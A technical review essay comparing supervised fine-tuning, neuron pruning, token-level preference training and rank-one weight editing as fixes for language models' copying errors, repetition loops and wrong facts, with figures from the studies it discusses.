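*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applies symbol tuning to speech, with class names such as "alpha" and "beta". The work of Yang and colleagues is a more useful successor for copying errors. Their invented-word prompts require a form that doesn't appear in the prompt.

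All the weights of Pythia 1.4B were fine-tuned on such prompts. Before training, the model ranked the right form first among four candidates on 5% of the test prompts, well below the 25% expected by chance. During training, it passed 90% within 50 steps of 32 prompts each. SFT can thus overcome a strong preference for copying very quickly, at least on the kind of task used in training.

Fine-tuning apparently did this without removing the tendency to copy. Yang and colleagues measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved when they blocked its attention to part of the prompt. Blocking the ending that the model would copy shifted the preference by 5.3 nats before training and by 2.3 to 7.6 nats for most of training. The effect of blocking the word that specifies the right ending grew from 2 nats to more than 20. The example still influenced the model, but the question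 came to influence it more. This is promising for useful copying, but they didn't test retrieval in this model.

In another run, the training prompts asked only for combinations of endings that their examples had already shown on a different word. The model took longer, and at step 250 it still strongly preferred the copied answer. From step 1,000 on, it ranked the right form first on 70% to 78% of prompts that asked for a combination missing from the examples. The training prompts therefore don't all have to ask for a missing combination.

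A small share of suitable data was also enough to nearly eliminate copying during continued pretraining. Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of SmolLM2-1.7B's training text with documents that define endings and then use them. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero. The model wrote the right form on 56% of prompts at that point and on nearly all of them by the end of training. Its loss on ordinary text changed by less than 0.001. Natural passages that only contained definitions had no such effect after a billion tokens, so the model needed training text that also used the definitions.

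Yang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights, on the same documents for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five reached or came close to a perfect score on the invented-word task, but none improved on outside tests of the ability to combine rules, by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 got worse on one of those tests, and OLMo-2 also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

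Yang and colleagues saw the same limit with a different kind of exercise. They had a language model rewrite real passages into short exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question that depends on the definition. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the original passages. On three classification datasets with made-up labels, the exercises raised accuracy by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points. Neither the datasets nor their labels had appeared in the exercises, so the model had learned something general about following labels defined in the prompt. Yet its preference for copying on the invented-word task didn't change.

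SFT can therefore generalize to new datasets yet fail on a new kind of problem. A training set meant to prevent copying errors would have to include several kinds: choosing a label, transforming a word, operating on a list, and combining rules.

### How many examples does fine-tuning need?

Pruning has an advantage when examples are scarce. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted the earlier pruning method to improve a model on one chosen task. They used ten examples to find the neurons that contributed most to the model's preferred answers, then pruned some of those neurons in a single layer. The table compares this method with full fine-tuning on the complete training sets for Llama 2 7B Chat.

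| Task | Original | Pruned with 10 examples | Fully fine-tuned | Size of training set | Pruning's gain as a share of SFT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 88.63% | 93.54% | 96.70% | 67,300 | 61% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 70.52% | 78.12% | 88.75% | 9,430 | 42% |
| Language inference | 63.11% | 63.78% | 90.07% | 393,000 | 2% |

Pruning worked well on sentiment, considering how little data it used. In language inference, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, pruning barely helped, while SFT raised accuracy by 27 points. Pruning can expose a skill that a model already has, but SFT can also teach it a new one. A plausible explanation for the difference is that Llama 2 could already recognise sentiment but had not learned to do inference in the way the dataset requires.

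Pruning also helped newer models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ and Qwen2.5 7B from 42.5% to 52.9% on a five-label sentiment task. There are no SFT results for these models to compare against.

Ali, Katz and colleagues use ten examples to choose which layer to prune and by how much, and the choice of examples seems to matter surprisingly little. When they drew five different sets of ten for Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, accuracy averaged 82.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points. This is surprising because the search covers 256 versions of Llama 2 (eight pruning levels in each of 32 layers), and a ten-question test has only 11 possible scores, so many versions must tie. They also describe the method as working without labels, which is true of the neuron scores, but choosing the layer and the amount to prune requires knowing the right answers.

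None of this measures copying errors, because the prompts contained no worked examples to copy from. The comparison also leaves out SFT on ten examples, so it doesn't show where fine-tuning starts to overtake pruning.

The main reason to prefer pruning in the ten-example study was a shortage of labelled data, which may rarely be a problem for copying errors. A short program can generate any number of prompts about vowels, letters or lists along with the right answers, and dictionaries can supply plurals and verb forms.

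### Do current models still make copying errors?

Someone planning such training should first check that the model still has the problem. On the invented-word test, recent models mostly don't. When Pythia 12B wrote its own answer, it produced the copied form on 47% of prompts. The eight models that preferred the right answer did so on 4% or fewer, and Qwen3 8B wrote the right form on 93% of prompts and the copied one on practically none. (Some of the eight often stopped after one ending, so a low copying rate didn't always mean a high score.)

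Larger commercial models also learn from examples in ways that copying can't easily explain. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can name the item two steps away in a graph. With 32 examples and no written reasoning, GPT-6.1-Terra was more than 80% accurate. A control with shuffled information indicated that the models weren't just ruling out wrong options. The experiment doesn't count copying errors, and none of these studies reports how often the largest current models make them.

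Copying can also take a less obvious form when the examples include long reasoning. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters worked solutions to similar problems. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one lowered it by 1% to 5% and three by 4% to 8%. Two of the models had trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the worked solutions, so SFT on good reasoning evidently didn't teach them to use such reasoning well as an example.

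Wang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to models copying steps and even conclusions from a similar problem, but the example they print is unconvincing. It concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model borrowed the idea of two groups of digits that each add up to about 18, and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even because the total is even, and a difference of 22 would leave one group with a sum of 7, less than the minimum of 10 for four different digits. The two sums must therefore be equal. In long reasoning, it can be hard to judge whether a borrowed step is wrong for the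 new problem.

Their remedies use prompting, not training. In the simplest, the model reasons with the worked solution in view, then answers from only the question and its own reasoning. This did better than ordinary one-shot prompting but worse than giving no example. In a longer procedure, the model compares the two problems and extracts a general strategy before solving the new one. This raised GPT-4.1's AIME score from 34% to 48%. SFT would have to do better than such prompting to be worth doing.

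### A fair test of fine-tuning

A proper comparison would start with a model that makes many copying errors, such as BLOOM 7B, which has a P(copy) of 0.76, and a newer model that still makes some. The training set would include dozens of task families and vary the number of examples, the format and the labels. Most prompts would leave out instructions, so that the model has to rely on the examples.

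The right answer should often, but not always, be missing from the examples in the prompt. In Ali and colleagues' vowel prompts it was always missing, so a model could have improved by learning to avoid every number in the examples. If the right answer appeared in the examples for a quarter of the training prompts, that shortcut would fail on those prompts.

A comparison of SFT and pruning should give both methods the same data for training and for choosing the best version, in amounts of perhaps 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts. One control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on ordinary instruction data, as in the symbol-tuning study, and another would be a model with randomly chosen neurons removed. Testing the original model with a one-sentence instruction would show whether either remedy is needed.

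All of these models would then take four tests:

| Test | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| New task families, right answer never among the example answers | Whether accuracy rises and copying errors fall |
| The same families, right answer among the example answers | Whether the model now avoids correct repetition |
| Exact copying from long and repetitive documents | Whether the model has lost useful copying |
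| Ordinary text and knowledge questions | Whether the remedy has done general damage |

The first test has to use whole families of prompts that were held out of training. If the model trains on plurals and past tenses, a test on gerunds is too similar, while a test on lists or made-up codes would show whether the training generalizes. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that SFT is most likely to fail at this kind of generalization. The test also needs enough prompts, because a rise from 89% to 92% is only about 1.3 standard errors with 300 prompts per model, but about 2.3 with 1,000.

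The retrieval tasks that Ali and colleagues used may be too easy for the third test, since Llama 3.1 got almost everything right. Exact copying is harder. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced text from contracts exactly in 56% of cases, and Qwen3 8B in 16%. A special decoding method raised Qwen3 8B's score to 35%, and adding SFT raised it to 96%. Fine-tuning can evidently change copying accuracy a lot, so the wrong training data might reduce it just as easily.

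The documents should also contain repeated passages. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that copying gets less accurate as the input becomes longer or more repetitive. The proposed explanation is that models find their place in the text partly by position and partly by matching the last few tokens, and matching fails when the same tokens occur in several places. A model trained with SFT to rely less on nearby matches could do well on short few-shot prompts and still lose its place in a contract that repeats standard clauses.

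## Repetition loops: preference training and weight edits on the same failure

The best direct comparison of training and weight editing deals with repetition loops, in which a model repeats its own output until it reaches the length limit. Lazaridis and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen3.5-4B. Preference training removed every loop they could detect, while editing 100 neurons reduced the number of loops by 43%. Yet the trained model finished only slightly more answers than the edited one. On Gemma 4 E4B, preference training had no net effect, while editing three neurons removed most of the loops.

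### How a loop starts

Loops are most common in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It counted a response as looping if the same string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. All nine models looped less at higher temperatures, which make the choice of each token more random.

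One of the small models, OpenThinker3-1.5B, learned from reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. At temperature 0, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A perfect copy would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the student must have learned imperfectly. The student also looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems, compared with 13% for the 20 easiest.

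But why should imperfect learning cause loops rather than ordinary mistakes? Pipis and colleagues consider a point in the reasoning where one difficult step makes progress and one easy step doesn't, such as restating a known fact. Suppose the teacher takes the easy step with probability p and the difficult one with probability 1 − p. If the student can't tell which of n possible steps is the right one, it fits the training data best by spreading the probability over all of them:

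each possible step forward: (1 − p)/n

the easy step: p

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each forward step has probability 0.14 and the easy step has probability 0.30. The teacher would usually move forward, but at temperature 0 the student takes the easy step because it is the most likely single step. That step returns the student to where it was, so it takes the same step again.

To test this, they trained a small transformer to find its way through a graph with five branches. The routes in the training data moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. At temperature 0, the model mostly shuttled between the start and the branching point. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, when picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained their models after a reader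 noticed an error.)

Loops can also arise when no step is especially hard. In another version of the task, the training routes followed one of five branches at random, so the model should have given each branch a probability of 20%. Small errors in its probabilities persisted from one visit to the next, so at temperature 0 it kept returning to the same branches and reached the goal only 44% of the time. When the researchers changed the training routes to favour branches not yet tried, the loops disappeared and the model always reached the goal. So far, this change to the training data has been shown to work only on a toy problem.

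Something similar happened on a real question, the one discussed earlier about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B misapplied the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

### How a loop keeps going

A loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. Pipis and colleagues produced this effect by replacing only 0.1% of the training routes in the graph task with routes that went back and forth forever. The trained model behaved normally at first, but once it had started to loop, its probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1.

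Language models seem to get stuck in loops partly because of where they direct their attention. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model attends mainly to the first few tokens of a text and to the most recent ones. Once the recent tokens are all repetition, they attract even more attention, and the model becomes almost certain of the next token. Raising the temperature then has little effect. If each token of a 100-token passage has a probability of 0.999, random sampling will still repeat the whole passage about 90% of the time.

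The model's internal states often start repeating before its wording does. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in a response by the model's internal state and found that the model began cycling through the same groups while still phrasing each sentence differently. Many sentences in this phase began with "But" or "Wait". A simple classifier that monitored the internal states predicted 64% to 76% of such loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens ahead. It raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses, so it would be better suited to triggering a second check than to cutting a response off.

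Duan and colleagues also built a set of 700 problems to provoke loops. The problems include logic puzzles and calculating square roots to hundreds of digits. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 62% of them. Two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5% when allowed to reason at length.

They report no clear relationship between looping and model size, which appears to contradict the AIME results. The type of loop may explain the difference. In their figures for the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated sentences fell from 10.4% of responses at 8 billion parameters to 4.3% at 32 billion, while loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Competition problems rarely call for hundreds of digits, so the AIME results would mostly reflect sentence loops.

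### Penalties on repeated tokens

The usual quick fix is a repetition penalty, which lowers the raw score of every token that has already appeared. With a penalty of r, a positive score s becomes s/r and a negative one becomes s × r. But correct text often reuses tokens, and the penalty lowers their scores too.

Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B to write a long Rust program, 30 times at each setting. They found no broken code with no penalty or with r = 1.15. With r = 1.30, 22 of the 30 attempts ran to the token limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented or invalid code. Rust's "writeln!" command writes a line of text, and a long program may need it dozens of times. The model started replacing it with "writable!", which doesn't exist. If "writeln!" had a score of 12 and "writable!" had 10, for example, dividing the first by 1.3 would lower it to 9.2, below the score of the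 wrong command. The same penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

The larger Gemma 4 31B wrote clean code at all three settings, and the test used only one prompt, so the safe limit will vary. A user can't easily know the limit in advance.

The sampling method in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, known as DRY, is a more selective alternative. It lowers a token's score only if the token would continue a sequence that has already occurred. Let n be the length of the longest stretch at the end of the text that also appears earlier, followed there by the candidate token. If n is at least some threshold L, then

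new score = old score − λ × βⁿ⁻ᴸ

With L = 2, λ = 1 and β = 2, the penalty is 1 point for a match of two tokens and 16 points for a match of six. Matching stops at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, which keeps the penalty from disrupting the layout of lists and the names of speakers in a dialogue.

In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY cut the share of tokens that extended a match of four or more tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. An ordinary repetition penalty cut it to 8.3%. Changing token scores equally often but without regard to matches left it at 12.1%, so DRY's effect depends on the matching. DRY also roughly halved the rate in Llama 3 70B without lowering its benchmark scores. Human judges preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons with the repetition penalty, and the penalty's formatting in 8%.

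However, that measure also counts correct repetition. On prompts that called for repetition, such as songs with a refrain, DRY again removed about half of it, and the user presumably wanted some of what was removed. DRY can also miss loops that aren't verbatim. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E2B for the 88 constellations, one list continued "48. Volans; 49. Volans" and so on to the end. The changing number breaks the match, so DRY would probably have let most of this through.

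### Preference training on whole answers

In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) compared several remedies for repetition in a system that explains banking software. A job that normally took 28 minutes sometimes took as long as 160, because the model kept repeating itself until it hit the token limit. It did this in three tasks: describing business rules, listing the methods that a piece of code calls, and writing flowcharts, where it wrote the closing word "endif" over and over.

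A presence penalty, which also penalizes tokens that have already appeared, solved the problem only for business rules. Beam search eliminated the loops in all 20 test runs when the search stopped as soon as it had five complete candidates. Without that rule, 60% of the runs still looped. Beam search had made copying worse in the translation systems described earlier, so it isn't a safe remedy for repetition in general.

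The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), with pairs made of a correct output and a faulty one in which a line occurred 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. If Δ is the change in an output's log probability relative to that copy, then

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the model responds.

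| Task | Loops before DPO | Loops after DPO | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 13–30% | 0% | 30 |
| Method calls | 60% | 2% | 25 |
| Flowcharts | 45% | 0% | 28 |

These are large improvements, although the tests were small. One failure in 25 cases would be 4%, so the 2% is presumably an average of several runs. Pairs with only two repetitions left 5% to 8% of outputs looping, and pairs with eight or more worked best.

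It's less certain what the model learned. An output's log probability is the sum over all its tokens, so DPO trains on every difference between the two outputs. In the published pair for method calls, repetition is the only difference. In the pair for business rules, the preferred output is a short summary, while the rejected one is very detailed, with numbering six levels deep, before it starts to repeat. A model could do well on pairs like the second by learning to write less.

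### Training on a single token

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) avoids this problem by training on one token at a time. *Antislop* (2025) introduced it to rid models of overused phrases. The paper also describes a sampler that backs up and tries again whenever a banned phrase appears. Frequent backtracking reduced generation speed by 69% to 96%, so it made sense to train the model to avoid these phrases instead.

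Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, adapts the method to loops under the name Antidoom. It works as follows:

1. Run the model at low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. Keep the outputs in which a passage repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters.
2. Find the first token of the first repeat. This is the rejected token.
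3. Collect up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that point. These are the preferred tokens.
4. Rebalance the collection so that a few very common tokens don't dominate it.
5. Train the model to favour the preferred tokens over the rejected one at that position, and stop early.

Suppose a model writes "The total is 17. Let me check. The total is 17. Let me check." and keeps repeating those two sentences. The repetition starts at the second "The", so the training example is the text before that word, with "The" as the rejected token and perhaps "So", "Adding" and "Since" as preferred ones.

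The rebalancing matters because many of the loops start with ordinary words, and a model that learned to avoid these words everywhere would reason badly. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" started 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%.

FTPO also limits side effects by penalizing changes to the raw scores. The penalty is loose for the tokens in the training example and strict for the rest of the vocabulary. Ordinary DPO works with probabilities, which must add up to 1, so raising or lowering one token's probability also affects the others.

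Liquid AI typically stops training once the preferred tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of the examples. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. On difficult maths and coding prompts, Antidoom reduced looping in the early LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4% of outputs. In Qwen3.5-4B, looping at temperature 0 fell from 22.9% to 1%. A second round of training can catch loops that start at new points after the first round.

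Benchmark scores rose in both models. Liquid AI credits this entirely to the removal of loops, since the training examples teach no new maths or programming. After training, both models did best at low temperatures and got worse near temperature 1. Many developers recommend higher temperatures for reasoning models, and the main benefit of those temperatures may have been fewer loops.

Pipis and colleagues likewise call temperature a stopgap. At temperature 1, their graph model mostly escaped its loops, but its routes were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner, because it still hadn't learned which branch to take. Antidoom could have the same limitation. It makes the token that starts a loop less likely, but doesn't teach the model the step it couldn't find.

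### Editing neurons and experts

Lazaridis and colleagues looked for a way to stop repetition loops without training. The four Gemma 4 models they studied often loop when asked for a long factual list, such as the constellations or every episode of the television series *The Wire*. With the worst combination of model and prompt, seven of eight outputs looped.

They captured an output that looped and scored the neurons in selected layers by their effect on the next token of the loop:

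score = −Σ (activation × gradient of the token's log probability)

The sum over positions in the text estimates how much the log probability would change if the neuron's output were zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 at some position contributes −0.6 there, so zeroing it should make the loop less likely. This estimate takes a single pass through the model, whereas Integrated Gradients takes many, but the estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with the activation.

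In the mixture-of-experts model, they instead compared how often the model used each expert before and during a loop. Three experts went from handling under 6% of tokens to over 60%.

The researchers used the scores only to find candidates. They then tried many edits, generated full outputs with each, and chose those that removed the most loops with the least damage to benchmark scores. In E4B they zeroed three of 430,080 neurons. In 31B they needed to zero 1,062, because the loops on *The Wire* and those on another series, *Firefly*, came from largely different neurons.

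Zeroing neurons didn't work as well in E2B. With the three highest-ranked neurons in layer 10 zeroed, the model still looped in 4 of 128 outputs, down from 13, and repeated other constellations instead. Flipping the sign of one neuron worked better, because its output then pushed against the loop. This neuron changed the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001 at any single position, but these small effects added up over hundreds of tokens. Edits to the later layers where the repeated word first became likely were less effective.

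The table shows the results on held-out prompts. Each model produced 96 outputs. The last column is calculated from the published averages for five matched random edits.

| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after | After random edits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron × −0.8, another × 3 | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B (mixture of experts) | 3 experts zeroed | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
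| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| All four (of 384) | | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

The chosen edits removed 34 loops, but random edits removed almost 13 on average, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the network in any way, or from chance. The evidence for a targeted effect is strongest in E4B, where the chosen edit beat all five random ones whether or not the model reasoned before answering. In the 26B model, the chosen experts did no better than random experts.

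The test was also narrow. Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of prompts the researchers had used to choose the edits, and all 46 loops occurred on those four. The other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, produced no loops before or after editing. The overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 18.0 after allowing for the small number of prompts. With the same allowance, none of the four models showed a clear reduction on its own.

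The most striking edit from the search flipped the sign of a single neuron in E2B and eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 outputs used to choose it. On the held-out prompts, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 outputs, fixing five but causing three new ones. The model also finished only 81 of those outputs, compared with 90 before the edit. The two-neuron version in the table removed more loops, but with reasoning turned on, the model finished only 33 of 48 outputs, down from 44.

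The neuron rankings were also unstable. For two loops on the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% on average in E4B and 20% in 31B. There doesn't seem to be a fixed set of loop neurons that a good enough score would identify. As in Ali and colleagues' search for copying neurons, finding edits that worked probably depended largely on testing many candidates.

### Both remedies on the same model

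Lazaridis and colleagues compared the two methods directly on 400 prompts that neither had used. They used 140 other prompts to choose the edit, which flipped the sign of 100 neurons in layer 12 of Qwen3.5-4B. For the preference training, they followed the Antidoom procedure and generated 20,000 pairs, of which about 10,800 remained after filtering. They trained one version with early stopping and another for one full pass through the data.

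| | Original | Edited | Trained, stopped early | Trained for a full epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops found by Antidoom's detector | 181 | 104 | 0 | 26 |
| Loops found by the researchers' own detector | 74 | 42 | 0 | 23 |
| Outputs that ended naturally | 95 | 166 | 189 | not given |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 88.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 15.4% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 77.8% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 55.4% |
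| Two-option sentences (WinoGrande) | 80.4% | 86.6% | 83.8% | 31.0% |

Preference training with early stopping removed loops better than the weight edit did. Training fixed all 181 looping outputs and introduced no new ones, while the edit fixed 111 and introduced 34, as measured by Antidoom's detector.

The gap is much smaller, though, when we count finished answers, which are what a user wants. Of the 181 outputs that training repaired, only 68 ended naturally, and the rest still hit the token limit. Of the 111 that the edit repaired, 57 ended naturally. Over all 400 prompts, the trained model finished just 23 more outputs than the edited one.

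Some of the unfinished outputs may have been making progress when they reached the 4,000-token limit, since hard problems can need more. Others may have been repeating the same ideas in different words. The counts don't distinguish these cases or show how many of the finished answers were right. On the benchmarks, the edited model did better at school maths and the trained model at yes/no questions, so neither has a clear advantage in general ability.

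The full-epoch version differed from the early-stopped version only in its stopping rule, yet it looped more and its scores collapsed. Its 31% on WinoGrande is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Because this kind of training can go wrong so easily, anyone who uses FTPO needs to test general ability during training as well as count loops.

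### Too few loops of the right kind

The result was reversed on Gemma 4 E4B. The Antidoom procedure produced 2,080 pairs for this model, about a tenth as many as for Qwen. Training on them fixed four loops on the held-out list prompts and caused four others, leaving the total at 18 of 96, whereas the three-neuron edit had reduced it to 2.

The small number of pairs may not be the only reason. Antidoom's standard prompts are mostly about reasoning, especially maths and coding, while the test used factual lists. If Lazaridis and colleagues generated the pairs from those standard prompts, the training data contained few loops of the kind in the test. They had chosen the edit using earlier wordings of the same list prompts, which gave it an advantage. A fairer test would use training pairs generated from a wide range of list prompts. E4B loops often enough on some lists to supply these pairs,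 and they wouldn't need labelling by hand.

The E4B result is therefore weak evidence against preference training in general. But it shows that a developer who can collect only a few relevant failures may do better with a small weight edit than with preference training, as in the earlier comparison of pruning and fine-tuning with ten examples.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

Some loops begin because the model lacks a fact. When asked for every episode of *The Wire*, Gemma 4 31B could use thousands of tokens proposing and rejecting one title, and at one point it wrote "I am looping". Lazaridis and colleagues studied this by raising the token limit to about 4,000 and 8,000 on three difficult lists. The table shows the results for 48 outputs from each version of the two larger models.

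| Model | Repetition loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced the number of loops, but endless self-correction replaced them, and both models finished fewer lists. A mild repetition penalty of 1.15 was more useful. Without any edit, it raised the number of finished outputs from 14 to 29 in the 26B model and from 16 to 18 in the 31B model. With both the penalty and the edits, the counts rose to 32 in the 26B model and 20 in the 31B model.

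The 31B edit also removed some useful repetition. Before writing out the constellations, the original model often checked its list letter by letter, ending with "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". At the 4,000-token limit, it produced a complete list in five of eight attempts. The edited model made this check in only one of eight attempts and kept correcting itself in the other seven.

Preference training can't supply a missing fact either. In Antidoom, the preferred tokens are the model's own alternatives at the point where the loop began. If the model doesn't know the title of an episode, its alternatives are other guesses or ways of putting off the answer. The title has to come from outside the model, through a document in the prompt, training text that contains it, or an edit that writes it into the weights.

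## Wrong facts and memorised text

Weight editing works reasonably well for correcting a single wrong fact, where there is one specific thing to change. For thousands of facts, there is now much better evidence for supervised fine-tuning. Removing weights from a finished model is a quick way to deal with memorised text, but the most convincing results come from changing what the model learns during training.

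### Rewriting one fact

The best-known editing method is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a store of keys and values. When a model processes "The Space Needle", the activations of the block's neurons at the last token of the name form a vector k, the key. The block's output, v = Wk, is the value, which carries information about the Space Needle to later layers.

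Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris:

1. Average the neurons' activations over 50 short random texts that end with the name. This gives the key k\*.
2. Search for an output v\* that makes "Paris" likely when the model is asked for the city. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still knows what kind of thing the Space Needle is.
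3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. To see what the edit does to other subjects, multiply the new matrix by some other key k:

W′k = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the Space Needle, s is 1 and the output becomes v\*. A subject with s = 0.05 gets 5% of the same change. The edit therefore barely affects most subjects, but it can also change the output for those whose keys resemble k\*.

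Meng and colleagues tested edits on CounterFact, a set of false statements that a model would not have learned in training. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the editing method ROME succeeded on nearly all of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also succeeded on the original prompts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

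An edit can also change what the model writes about related facts. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model described Curie as "known for inventing the first vaccine". The edit did more than insert one word, but the result also shows that a model can generate false details that support whatever an editor writes into it. ROME also works in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs its own edit.

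### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored the model's original internal states one at a time. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state presumably carries the fact. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in a middle layer recovered 8.7 of them.

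Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the place where tracing finds a fact isn't necessarily the best place to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew, and edited each fact at several different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. The tracing results explained 1.6% on their own, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

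ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But they got the same result when they measured success on reworded prompts and similar subjects. They also tried erasing facts, where knowing a fact's location ought to help most. Across five versions of the task and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

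They suggest this happens because a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. For copying errors, this means that the neurons that promote a copied answer aren't necessarily the best ones to prune, even if a score identifies them correctly. Lazaridis and colleagues similarly found that edits to the late layers that first favoured the repeated word were less effective against repetition loops.

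If the explanation is right, it also means that an edit may leave the old fact in place and merely outweigh it.

### Testing edits as a user would

Papers on model editing used to report success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) got 38.5% when they used six methods to correct wrong answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. The questions came from QAEdit, their collection of 19,249 items from three standard question-answering datasets. Each edit started from the original model, so edits could not interfere with each other.

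Harder questions explain only a small part of the drop. On ZsRE, an older editing benchmark, average success across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when the researchers changed only how they tested the edits. The older tests had two serious flaws. They used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct answer so far and asks only for the next token, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens. They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer.

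The table shows how the cut-off affects results for Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In all four rows, the model writes its own answer without teacher forcing. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once.

| Prompt and stopping rule | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, cut at the right length | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
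| Question only, model stops by itself | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| With instructions, cut at the right length | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| With instructions, model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" in a loop. Others added irrelevant or false statements. None of this showed up in the old tests, not even the loops. A more lenient judge would give higher scores, since an answer followed by irrelevant text is arguably still right.

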